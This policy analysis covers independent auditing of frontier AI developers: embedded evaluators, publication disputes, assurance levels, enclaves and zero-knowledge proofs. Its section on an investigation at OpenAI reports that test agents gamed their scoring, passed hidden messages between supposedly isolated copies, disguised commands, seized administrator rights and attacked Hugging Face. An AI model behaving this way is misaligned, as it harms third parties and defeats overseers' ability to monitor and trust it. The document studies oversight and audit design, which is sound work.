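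Londono (2026) wrote *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* for the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government. Londono calls the accord a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg described it to reporters as "a start". But Trump still opposes federal legislation, so the companies have little reason to expect a weak audit now to lead to a mandatory one later.

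### Government testers who answer to the White House

Government testers don't need developers' fees, but they answer to political appointees. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, is part of the Commerce Department, whose head the president can dismiss at any time. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, another presidential appointee, chairs the task force that agreed on the December dates.

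If CAISI found a serious fault in a leading American model, its report could embarrass an administration that wants American AI to dominate and has praised developers for "tremendous self-policing". Officials could delay the report or narrow the next test. They could also press for a harsher report on a company that had quarrelled with the president. Outsiders would struggle to detect either kind of pressure.

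This concern comes from how the agency is set up, not from a known case of interference. CAISI has published assessments of the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, but those reports carried little political risk in Washington. A critical report on an American company's newest model would be a better test of CAISI's independence. Congress could reduce the risk of interference by requiring the agency to send its findings to Congress and the White House at the same time and to publish a version by a fixed date.

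### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and after several chief executives called for this kind of scrutiny, Anthropic named Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) reported that the company had started to give "employee-like access" to a team from METR, which had already reviewed several of the company's risk reports. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and was then in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. OpenAI plans to let outside groups test its models during training, when there is still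 time to change them.

Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can read this material in private and publish their conclusions. Anthropic wants them to have relevant expertise, to hold no shares in the company they assess and not to depend on it financially or operationally. But Anthropic pays Faculty, and said when it announced the arrangement that this wasn't how it should work, according to the headline of an earlier story linked in Stan (2026), *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*.

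More than 100 people set out stricter terms in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024, and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan. They set five conditions:

- Independence. Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. Frontier AI companies don't own or govern them, have no other significant business with them and don't pay them according to what they find.
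- Several viewpoints. Each company embeds more than one organisation, and evaluators can report where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
- Transparency. Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact only to protect certain critical interests, such as security and intellectual property, and only within a time limit.
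- Protection from retaliation. A company can't use lawsuits to punish an evaluator for an unwelcome finding, and the evaluator has reason to trust that its funding will continue.
- Access equal to that of the company's own highly privileged staff, including private conversations with employees. Data belonging to customers and other third parties can stay protected.

The ban on other significant business with developers is most important for consulting companies. Accenture helps large businesses adopt AI, so its dealings with the developers whose models it recommends could be worth far more than an evaluation. A public list of those dealings would let readers judge the conflict of interest. Hugging Face could have the opposite conflict, since it hosts open models that compete with Anthropic's.

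The letter is much weaker on how evaluators are selected. Its signatories tell companies to rely on independent evaluators, but the companies still choose the evaluators. The signatories also say little about who would check an evaluator's work, beyond asking for conditions like theirs to be standardised and enforced. As a first step, they point to AEF-1, a standard set of terms that a few evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, have begun to use. Several signatories work for evaluation organisations that stand to gain access and funding from such arrangements, although Hinton, Russell and Narayanan work at universities.

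Embedding may also weaken an evaluator's independence over time. People who share an office with engineers learn which records to ask for, but they may come to share the engineers' assumptions or hope for a job at the company. Goyal and colleagues contrast a few embedded evaluators who have deep access with many outside auditors who have less access but greater independence. A developer can have both, and the letter's signatories want embedded work to add to outside research, not replace it.

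### The dispute over publication

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI promised evaluators "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Reuters relied on two unnamed people who knew about the talks.

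The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. They were discussing whether to have employees watch the evaluators at work, and whether to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Having employees watch could discourage staff from speaking candidly, and candid conversation is one of the main benefits of working on site. Barring evaluators from working at two companies at once would be expensive while so few people can do the work.

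According to Reuters' sources, both companies still wanted strict control on 5 October, but Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. A week later, Anthropic announced that METR had the right to publish.

The companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before control their own methods and findings and decide what to publish. It keeps the right to review and approve reports from new firms while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It usually removes secret details, and evaluators can tell readers when it has made large cuts.

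Anthropic's reply confirms part of the story. A right to approve a new firm's report is hard to reconcile with publishing "without editorial control", even if Anthropic intends it to be temporary. This right also applies to firms that have had no chance to build a public reputation, which makes them easier to pressure. OpenAI's position is more limited, but a redaction can still remove the main point of a finding. For example, an evaluator might discover that a particular training method taught a model to deceive its users. The method would be a trade secret, but it would also be the explanation that other researchers most need.

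Reuters' reporters also saw a contract stating that companies already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without company consent. Some developers have therefore accepted more freedom for evaluators than the October talks suggest. As a compromise, a contract could give the company, say, 30 days to propose cuts and have a neutral expert decide any that the evaluator disputes. Technical ways of protecting secrets could reduce the number of disputes.

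### The investigation at OpenAI

The outside investigation of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face is the best public example of how these terms work in practice. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They published their findings on 26 August 2026 in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

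OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which AI agents try to break into software and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, mostly about how to cheat.

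Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flags. But they wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would read their records and reject a flag they had obtained improperly. About 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked and secondarily to steal answers. Most were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI called HPIM, for "highly-persistent internal model".

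OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions on 29 July:

1. Which models were involved, and was OpenAI using them internally or only testing them?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to hide what they were doing?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the test itself contribute to their behaviour?

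OpenAI asked for the last of these. The agreement excluded everything else, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents got into its systems, and whether its planned repairs would help. The investigators also didn't examine how training had produced the behaviour or whether it was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, although agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

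Some of the most important failures therefore fell outside the investigation. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, point out that an OpenAI team had seen an agent using a message board in late May. According to OpenAI's own report, as summarised by Fortune (2026), the company didn't learn of the attack until a week after it happened, because its monitoring was inadequate. The three investigators had no mandate to check that account and didn't see it before publication. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also credits the security firm CrowdStrike with helping to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike worked as OpenAI's adviser.

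#### Checking evidence that OpenAI supplied

The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data. The first batch contained about 285 transcripts, which recorded what individual agents did and wrote in their reasoning. OpenAI had picked these transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion. A sample chosen that way can show a lot about agents that joined the attack, but much less about those that saw it and stayed out.

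The first visit lasted two days and was supposed to be the only one. After the investigators questioned how OpenAI had built the dataset, the company invited them back on 5 and 6 August and again on 15 and 16 August. For the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. The investigators also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers.

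To test whether the larger set was complete, the team picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in the dataset accounted for well over 95% of relevant activity on the message board. Parts of many transcripts were missing, so the records covered a bit over 90% of that activity. This is a good method for any auditor who has to rely on a company's selection of records, because a company that left out awkward transcripts would probably leave messages with no known author.

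The agents might also have altered the evidence. In over 7% of the transcripts, an agent had disguised one command as another. The cases the investigators found were all small experiments and easy to spot. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had changed the messages significantly, but couldn't rule it out.

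They also couldn't run HPIM. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This may have been a sensible precaution, but it meant that nobody outside OpenAI could test whether the model would do the same thing in a slightly different situation. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation would need complete transcripts, staff interviews, and the ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour. Such an investigation could take weeks or months.

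#### Dependence on OpenAI's tools and goodwill

METR took no fee, in line with its usual policy, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far too long for three people to read in six days. The investigators had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them instead, and the copies produced well over 1,000 pages of reports. The copies made mistakes that the team sometimes didn't notice for a while. One summarised a malicious and deceptive act without making clear that it was malicious or deceptive.

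GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title as the report, estimates that it accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. A model that sympathised with copies of itself could mislead an investigation without lying outright. The team saw no specific evidence that the model had intentionally understated anything, but warned that the model's biases had probably influenced its own impressions. Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, also reports that the researchers worried that relying on OpenAI's models could weaken the investigation. An investigator with its own budget could have another company's model check a sample of the work, although OpenAI would have to let that model see its transcripts.

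OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the team paraphrased others. They stated at the front of the report that, apart from removals noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Such a statement is very useful to readers who can't see the original.

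OpenAI also gave comments that led the team to change the report's structure, emphasis and tone. Correcting factual errors that a company identifies makes a report more accurate, but the investigator should decide what to emphasise. METR acknowledged in a footnote that it felt pressure because it needs good relationships with companies and didn't want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. These considerations affected its judgement while editing and negotiating redactions, though it stood by its conclusions.

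Both METR and Greenblatt call the exercise an excellent precedent. It produced a detailed account that OpenAI had no legal duty to allow, and the company gave the team more data each time the team found gaps. But OpenAI could have ended the work at any point, and METR could not have compelled it to continue.

| | External auditor under the accord | Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Investigation at OpenAI |
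|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Developer | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Payment | Developer hires the auditor | Anthropic pays Faculty, while METR's policy is to take no fee | No fee, but about $400,000 in free model use |
| Scope | Broad terms in the accord, standards written by the developer | Established evaluators choose their methods, according to Anthropic | Seven questions agreed with OpenAI |
| Publication | No duty in the December commitments | METR publishes, Anthropic approves new firms' reports | METR published after OpenAI's redactions |
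| Oversight | No official body | No official body | No official body |

Developers have given up more control over publication than over any other part of voluntary audits. They still choose which evaluators get access, so an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be tactful.

### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026, before these arrangements existed, Brundage and colleagues proposed a way to describe how far readers can trust an audit. They define four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

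| Level | What it offers | Can auditors do it now? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Conclusions mainly about one system, relying heavily on information from the company | Yes, it matches the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | A wider view of the company's risks, with more private information and less reliance on its statements | Proposed as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust across systems and decision-making | No |
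| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | No |

Suppose a developer claims that none of its models escaped a test environment last year. An AAL-1 auditor might read the incident reports the company provides. At AAL-2, the auditor could also interview staff and compare the reports with records of how the company used its computers, to look for unreported incidents. At AAL-4, the auditor would need confidence in the logs even if the company was trying to hide something. The OpenAI investigation was probably closest to AAL-1, because it covered one incident and used data that OpenAI supplied, although the check on 100 messages provided some verification beyond the company's own account.

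Readers learn more from a level than from the word "audited", but a level doesn't measure independence directly. An auditor with very deep access could still work for a client that chose it and might drop it. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose separate safeguards. Auditors would have to disclose financial relationships, and people moving between developers and auditors would have to wait before starting. Standard contract terms would make it harder for developers to shop around for a lenient auditor. Companies could correct factual errors in a report but not influence its conclusions.

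They also want audit findings to expire when the facts behind them change. An auditor might state, for example, that the findings hold only for a named model with a named set of filters. If the developer replaced a filter, the findings would lapse until the auditor had checked the replacement. Slow-changing matters, such as how a company makes safety decisions, would get occasional deep reviews, and automated checks would cover the rest.

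### What financial audit can teach

Financial auditors have faced the same conflicts for much longer. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other work there, much of it consulting. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding large debts. In 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the public companies they audit, and required independent directors to hire and oversee the auditor. It also set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that inspects audit firms and can fine them or bar them from auditing public companies.

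Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. The government would approve its standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It could, for example, inspect a sample of past audits to check whether the auditor had enough evidence for each conclusion. This would provide oversight that all the current arrangements lack. But a US version could face the same political pressure as CAISI, so it would help to give its leaders fixed terms and fund it from fees set by law.

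The six companies in the accord could also make their auditors more independent without a new law. They have agreed to aim for a meeting of an independent board committee, but only to review compliance. If that committee also chose the auditor, set its fee and received its report before managers did, the executives responsible for a release would have less influence over the auditor. This would reduce the conflict of interest but not remove it, because directors still have a duty to the company.

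Financial auditing is a poor model for how to pay AI auditors, because audited companies still pay their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives. One possibility is a shared fund. If six developers each contributed $20 million a year, an independent body would have $120 million to choose and pay auditors for all of them. A developer that disliked a report then couldn't cut off the auditor's income or replace the auditor with a friendlier one.

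### Who should accredit auditors

With accreditation, developers and governments would know which auditors are competent. Brundage and colleagues propose several tiers of certification, with extra endorsements for specialist subjects. An auditor might qualify to examine a company's computer security, for instance, but not its tests of whether a model could help someone with biological weapons. The proposed FRONTIER Act would go further by having the government license verifiers for the largest developers.

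Many of the people proposing these schemes would be affected by them. *Frontier AI Auditing* has co-authors from METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and UL Solutions, all of which assess AI or other products. Desai also wants minimum qualifications, independent quality reviews and accreditation where appropriate, and praises a joint offering from the accountants' body AICPA and the AI insurance company AIUC. The offering combines a standard examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. Frequent retesting is a good idea for systems that change so often, but an endorsement from another seller of assessments is weak evidence that this version works.

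The qualifications required of auditors could decide which firms get the work. If accreditation depended mainly on experience with formal assurance, it would favour firms like Schellman over METR, which knows much more about how frontier models cheat on tests. If it depended only on technical skill, auditors might not notice that a company had ignored its own safety rules. Desai accepts that neither background is enough for every part of an audit, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work in groups.

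An accrediting body could also measure skill directly by giving candidates models with planted faults, as AuditBench did, and company records containing a hidden breach of policy. Candidates would pass if they found the problems without raising too many false alarms. Real faults may be harder to find than planted ones, and the body would need to keep changing its tests, but testing would be fairer to new auditors than judging them by reputation or years in business.

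## Trade secrets, security and inspection without disclosure

Even an honest, independent auditor can leak what a developer shows it. Developers cite this risk as a reason to limit inspections. Their objection combines a legal claim about trade secrets with a practical worry about security.

### What the law protects

Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and if it has economic value because people who could profit from it don't know it and can't easily find it out by proper means. The EU's 2016 trade secrets directive has a very similar test.

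The weights of a closed model easily meet both conditions, as do unpublished training code and methods. Weights that anyone can download don't qualify. The web pages in a training set aren't secret, but how the developer chose and filtered them may be.

Internal safety results are harder to classify. A failed training method may qualify as a trade secret, because learning that it failed could save a rival months. A developer that hides a result only because it would alarm customers has a weaker claim, since the secrecy doesn't protect it from a competitor.

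Trade-secret law punishes people who obtain or reveal a secret improperly, for example by theft or by breaking a promise of confidence. It doesn't give a company a general right to refuse inspection. A developer that shows its code to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement keeps its trade secret, because the agreement is a reasonable protective measure. Courts can also order disclosure on confidential terms, as Judge Caproni did with New York's DNA software. This leaves the developer with a narrower but valid objection that an auditor might break the agreement or lose the material, and that a court can't make the secret private again once it has been published.

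### What an inspection could leak

Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by evaluators unlikely, but they describe several ways they could happen. An evaluator who studies a model's safety filters learns which tricks get past them. An evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how between them. A dishonest evaluator could use a version of the model without refusals to plan a cyberattack.

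Even output probabilities can reveal part of a model's design. In its last step, a language model multiplies d internal numbers by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, which may have 100,000 entries. The lists of scores can therefore vary in only d independent directions, so someone who collects more than d complete lists can calculate d, which is a good clue to the model's size.

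These leaks harm different people. A stolen training method mainly costs the developer money, a leaked way around a safeguard mainly endangers the public, and leaked chat logs harm users. Stolen weights both cost the developer money and endanger the public. Bad publicity from an accurate report also costs the developer money, but that isn't a reason to prevent the audit.

Commercial and security harms also differ in whether money can remedy them. An auditor's insurer can compensate a developer for lost sales, but compensation doesn't stop criminals from using a leaked jailbreak. A developer that refuses access should therefore have to specify which harm it fears.

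### Confidentiality agreements and reading rooms

The least technical protection is a non-disclosure agreement that specifies what is secret, who may see it and what the report may contain. Once the auditor has signed it, the developer puts the documents in a room on its premises, where auditors read them under supervision. Charnock and colleagues list further measures that other industries use routinely, such as screening staff, recording who opened which file, and giving auditors temporary accounts that expire automatically.

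The developer can also match access to the question. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, distinguish four kinds of information:

- structural, such as safety policies and organisation charts
- procedural, such as internal reports and descriptions of controls
- operational, such as interviews and incident records
- technical, such as logs and code.

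An auditor may not need to see the code to check whether a safety committee met before a release. Gomez and colleagues accept that technical information improves an audit but increases the security risk.

A reading room works for a model of any size and mainly requires staff time. Charnock and colleagues warn that companies may lack people with the time and experience to run these safeguards. Because auditors will remember what they read, the developer has to trust their discretion. The auditors also have to trust that the developer hasn't left out an awkward document, although they can test this by sampling, as METR's team did at OpenAI.

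A confidentiality agreement can also hide a danger from the public. US law protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. It doesn't protect an auditor who goes to the press, and a dangerous model may be legal. The agreement should therefore state that auditors can report serious dangers to a regulator.

### Interfaces that return only results

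Auditors can't fine-tune a model or examine its activations by reading documents. A remote analysis interface lets them do this without receiving the weights:

1. The developer gives the auditor a small dummy model with the same layout as the real one.
2. The auditor writes a program, such as a lie detector, and tries it on the dummy.
3. The developer checks that the program won't copy anything it shouldn't.
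4. The developer runs the program on the real model, on its own servers.
5. The auditor receives the results.

Limiting how much data an auditor can download makes the weights very hard to steal. The lie detector that Goyal and colleagues tested used 256 numbers from a hidden layer for each reply. For 3,000 replies, at four bytes a number, that comes to about 3 MB. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model, at two bytes each, take up 140 GB. With a limit of 10 MB a day, an auditor could download the data for the lie detector on the first day, but copying the weights would take about 38 years.

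The limit on how much data the program can return doesn't protect small secrets. A system prompt or a patient's record takes up only a few kilobytes, so somebody also has to check the output.

Such an interface greatly reduces the developer's need to trust the auditor, but the auditor has to trust the developer more, because the developer could run the program on a different model or alter the results. The developer also sees the auditor's test questions and could train the next model to answer them. An auditor may be unable to share questions that contain classified material. Solving both problems requires a computer that neither side can secretly control.

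### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a sealed environment inside a computer. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory so that the machine's owner can't read it. The hardware also produces a signed certificate, called an attestation, that identifies the software running inside.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used an enclave to run an audit in which the developer and the auditor don't have to trust each other:

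1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test program and questions.
2. The enclave starts up with published software. The developer and the auditor both check its attestation.
3. The developer sends the weights to the enclave in encrypted form, and the auditor sends the tests in the same way. Neither can read the other's material.
4. The enclave runs the tests and releases a single overall result. A new attestation links this result to the hashes of the model and the tests. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing even one number in the file changes the hash.
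5. The attestation goes into a public log.

A test of this on Amazon's cloud used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, compressed to 4 bits per weight. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens a second and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. An ordinary graphics processor (GPU) ran the uncompressed model at 202 tokens a second and cost $0.12 for the same number of tokens, so the audit cost about 48 times as much.

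Most of that difference came from running the model on a general-purpose processor, since the same compressed model cost $2.61 on a similar processor without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect an enclave on a suitable GPU to cost perhaps five times as much as normal use. Compression also changed the model they were testing. The compressed version scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test in the enclave, compared with 58.9% for the full version on the GPU.

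The developer and the auditor both have to trust the company that makes the enclave. They can run the same audit on several makers' hardware, which makes a false result less likely. But this makes a leak more likely, because a flaw in any one enclave could expose the weights.

Companies already use enclaves commercially. Microsoft Azure runs language models in one and publishes which versions of the model, software and system prompt it has approved, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). But *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI's account of a meeting in May, reports that current enclaves are generally impractical for frontier models whose weights take up several terabytes. They also give limited protection against skilled attackers who can physically reach the hardware. This matters for audits because the developer,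 whose claims are in doubt, may own the data centre.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers it used, such as a model's weights. The developer first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. It can then prove that those weights produce a given answer to a given prompt.

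To build the proof, the developer turns the model's calculation into equations between polynomials. The checker doesn't test every step. Two different polynomials of degree D can agree at no more than D points, so if the checker picks one of N possible points at random,

P(a false equation passes) ≤ D / N.

With a degree of about a million (2^20) and 2^124 possible points, the chance is at most 2^−104. The developer also mixes in random numbers so that the values the checker sees reveal nothing about the weights.

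South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) proposed using zero-knowledge proofs to certify a private model's test scores, but the method was too slow to be practical for large models. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model.

Proofs of this kind have since become much faster to produce. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) describes FlashProve, which Anthropic and several academic partners released in November 2026. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. One H100, a standard AI chip, handled about 110 tokens a second, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 MB, and an ordinary processor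 can check it in about 17 seconds. The only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin's *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026).

Proving an answer still takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as producing it. A developer couldn't afford to prove every answer, but proving one in 1,000 would add only 7% to 9% to its computing bill.

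Other recent systems make different compromises:

| System | Largest model in the tests | Cost | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave audit (Schnabl and colleagues) | 8 billion parameters, compressed | 48 times the cost of a normal GPU | Yes, if the enclave is secure |
| FlashProve (Pogorelec) | 400 billion | 72 to 94 times normal GPU time | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 41 to 50 times normal GPU time | No |
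| FlashProve-Next | 30 billion, tested in part | 450 seconds of GPU time for one proof on a 0.6-billion model | Designed to, but the security proof is unfinished |

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved a 4,096-token request to Qwen2.5-32B for 6.4 cents. Unlike FlashProve, Sable checks every token of the reply and how the model chose it. But each proof reveals a little about the calculation, and about 20,000 proofs would be enough to expose the weights. Sable therefore suits companies that host open-weight models better than developers of closed ones.

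The proofs from FlashProve and Sable cover a slightly different model from the one companies normally run. Models usually work with rounded decimals, and the rounding can vary with the hardware and the order of additions. A proof needs exact arithmetic, so both systems replace the model with a version that uses whole numbers. Sable's version chose the same most likely token as the original in 86.3% of positions and scored 81.8% on a general knowledge test, compared with 83.2% for the original.

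Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, an independent project despite its name, tries to prove what the ordinary model did by allowing for rounding and checking random samples of the work. If a share σ of the work is bad, k samples all miss it with probability

(1 − σ)^k.

If a company skipped half of the computation (σ = 0.5), seven samples would catch it 99% of the time. Song uses 105 samples in each of three groups, because a dishonest company could keep generating proofs in private until one passed. But at the default setting, a company could still skip just under half of the computation and pass. Lowering that limit to 10% makes a proof take about 6.6 times as much computation.

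Proofs can also cover training, but only on a much smaller scale. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) tested models with up to 13 billion parameters, and proving the part of the work it covers took up to 131 seconds for 512 tokens. A large model trains on trillions of tokens, so an auditor could check only a tiny sample.

A zero-knowledge proof requires the public to trust the mathematics and the software, but not the developer, the auditor or a chip maker. Anthropic's team wrote machine-checked proofs of FlashProve's main guarantees, but it doesn't promise that its paper, those proofs and the working code all match. A zero-knowledge proof also can't show that a model is safe, or that the model didn't recognise a test and change its behaviour.

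### Is the audited model the deployed one?

An auditor who has tested a closed model may not know whether customers get the same one, since the company might save money by answering some requests with a substitute. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists the likely substitutes: a smaller model, a compressed copy, a fine-tuned version or a different model altogether.

Comparing answers takes fewer resources than any other check, but it is unreliable. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a statistical test that requires only the text of the replies and the weights of the advertised model. The test is weakest when a company uses another model for only a few replies. *CertClaim* (2026) points out that many such tests mistake a legitimate change of settings for a substitution.

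With FlashProve, the auditor could proceed as follows:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes once per model.
2. The developer proves that its answers in the audit came from those weights, and the audit report names the commitment.
3. After the model has been in use for a while, the auditor picks past replies at random, with the customers' permission.
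4. The developer has to prove that each of them came from the same weights.

If the company secretly used a cheaper model for 5% of requests, and each proof reliably exposed any substitution in the request it covered, 60 proofs would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^60) of catching at least one. For requests of 1,024 tokens, the 60 proofs would take about nine minutes on one H100.

In practice the auditor would need more proofs. Solberg notes that by default a FlashProve proof checks only one token of a reply, and a cheaper model will often choose the same token. If it does so 80% of the time, each random request has only a 1% chance of exposing the company, and the auditor needs about 300 proofs, which take 47 minutes of GPU time.

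The developer would also have to serve the whole-number version of the model to its customers. FlashProve's version disagreed with the original on 6.8% and 9.4% of tokens in two sets of text. At those rates, if the developer served the original, 300 proofs would produce 20 to 28 mismatches even if it were honest, and these would hide the three or so that came from cheating.

An enclave can also link an audit to the model that customers use. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the customer's enclave loads a model only if its hash matches that of the audited model, and each reply includes an attestation with the audit result. The method works only for models that fit in an enclave.

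Matching weights don't prove that the whole system is unchanged. A commitment to the weights alone would not have revealed xAI's change to Grok's instructions, for example. Song's commitment also covers hidden prompts and the rules for choosing tokens, and Azure's attestations cover the system prompt. An auditor who cares about behaviour in practice should require the developer to commit to the filters as well.

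### Source-code clauses in trade agreements

Trade agreements can also limit a government's power to inspect foreign software. Article 19.16 of the USMCA, the 2020 agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, bars each country from requiring a company from another to hand over its source code, or give access to it, as a condition of importing, distributing, selling or using the software. The ban also covers algorithms expressed in the code.

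As an exception, regulators and courts can require a company to make its code available to the regulator for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. According to a footnote, this doesn't affect the code's status as a trade secret.

Under this exception, a Canadian regulator investigating a complaint about ChatGPT could demand the relevant code from OpenAI. A Canadian law that made OpenAI show its code to a private auditor before selling ChatGPT in Canada would be much harder to defend, because the exception requires a specific inquiry and mentions only public authorities. Canada could argue that a regulator may appoint an outside expert to help it, but the article is unclear on this.

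It is also unclear whether the clause protects weights, which are numbers learned in training rather than source code that someone wrote. A developer could argue that weights and code together express an algorithm, which under the agreement is a defined sequence of steps for solving a problem. A government could avoid much of this argument by asking for test results, remote analysis or a zero-knowledge proof, none of which requires the developer to hand over its code.

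The clause doesn't restrict how the United States treats its own companies, so it doesn't limit American audits of OpenAI or Anthropic. The EU isn't a member of the USMCA, but some of its own trade agreements, including the one with the UK, contain similar clauses. In 2023 the US government withdrew its support for a source-code clause in talks at the World Trade Organization, saying it needed room to regulate technology companies.

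### When the secret is the finding

Auditors can keep some secrets because readers don't need them to understand the result. Others are part of what the auditor found:

| Secret | Can the auditor report without revealing it? | How |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Remote analysis, an enclave or a zero-knowledge proof |
| Users' conversations | Usually | Publish totals and remove identifying details |
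| The auditor's test questions | Yes | Run them in an enclave |
| A flaw in a safeguard | For a while | Report that it exists, and give details after the repair |
| Illegal or copyrighted training data | Only in part | Name the kind of material, and tell the owner or the authorities |
| A training method that causes harm | Often not | Publish enough for other developers to avoid it |

Publishing a flaw in a safeguard immediately could help criminals, which is a good reason to delay the report. The delay needs a fixed limit, or the developer could keep putting off the report by not repairing the flaw.

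A harmful training method is the hardest case, because other developers need to know about it to avoid the same fault. Publishing the method takes a commercial advantage from its owner, but the public is endangered if another developer repeats the mistake. The auditor could describe the part that caused the harm and leave out the settings that make the method efficient.

New York's DNA software, FST, shows the limits of the technical solutions. An enclave could have tested FST and returned its error rates without showing anyone the code. A zero-knowledge proof could have confirmed that the program ran exactly as written, including the undisclosed function that discarded evidence. Defendants would still not have known about the 0.97 rule, which they needed to know to challenge the results in court.
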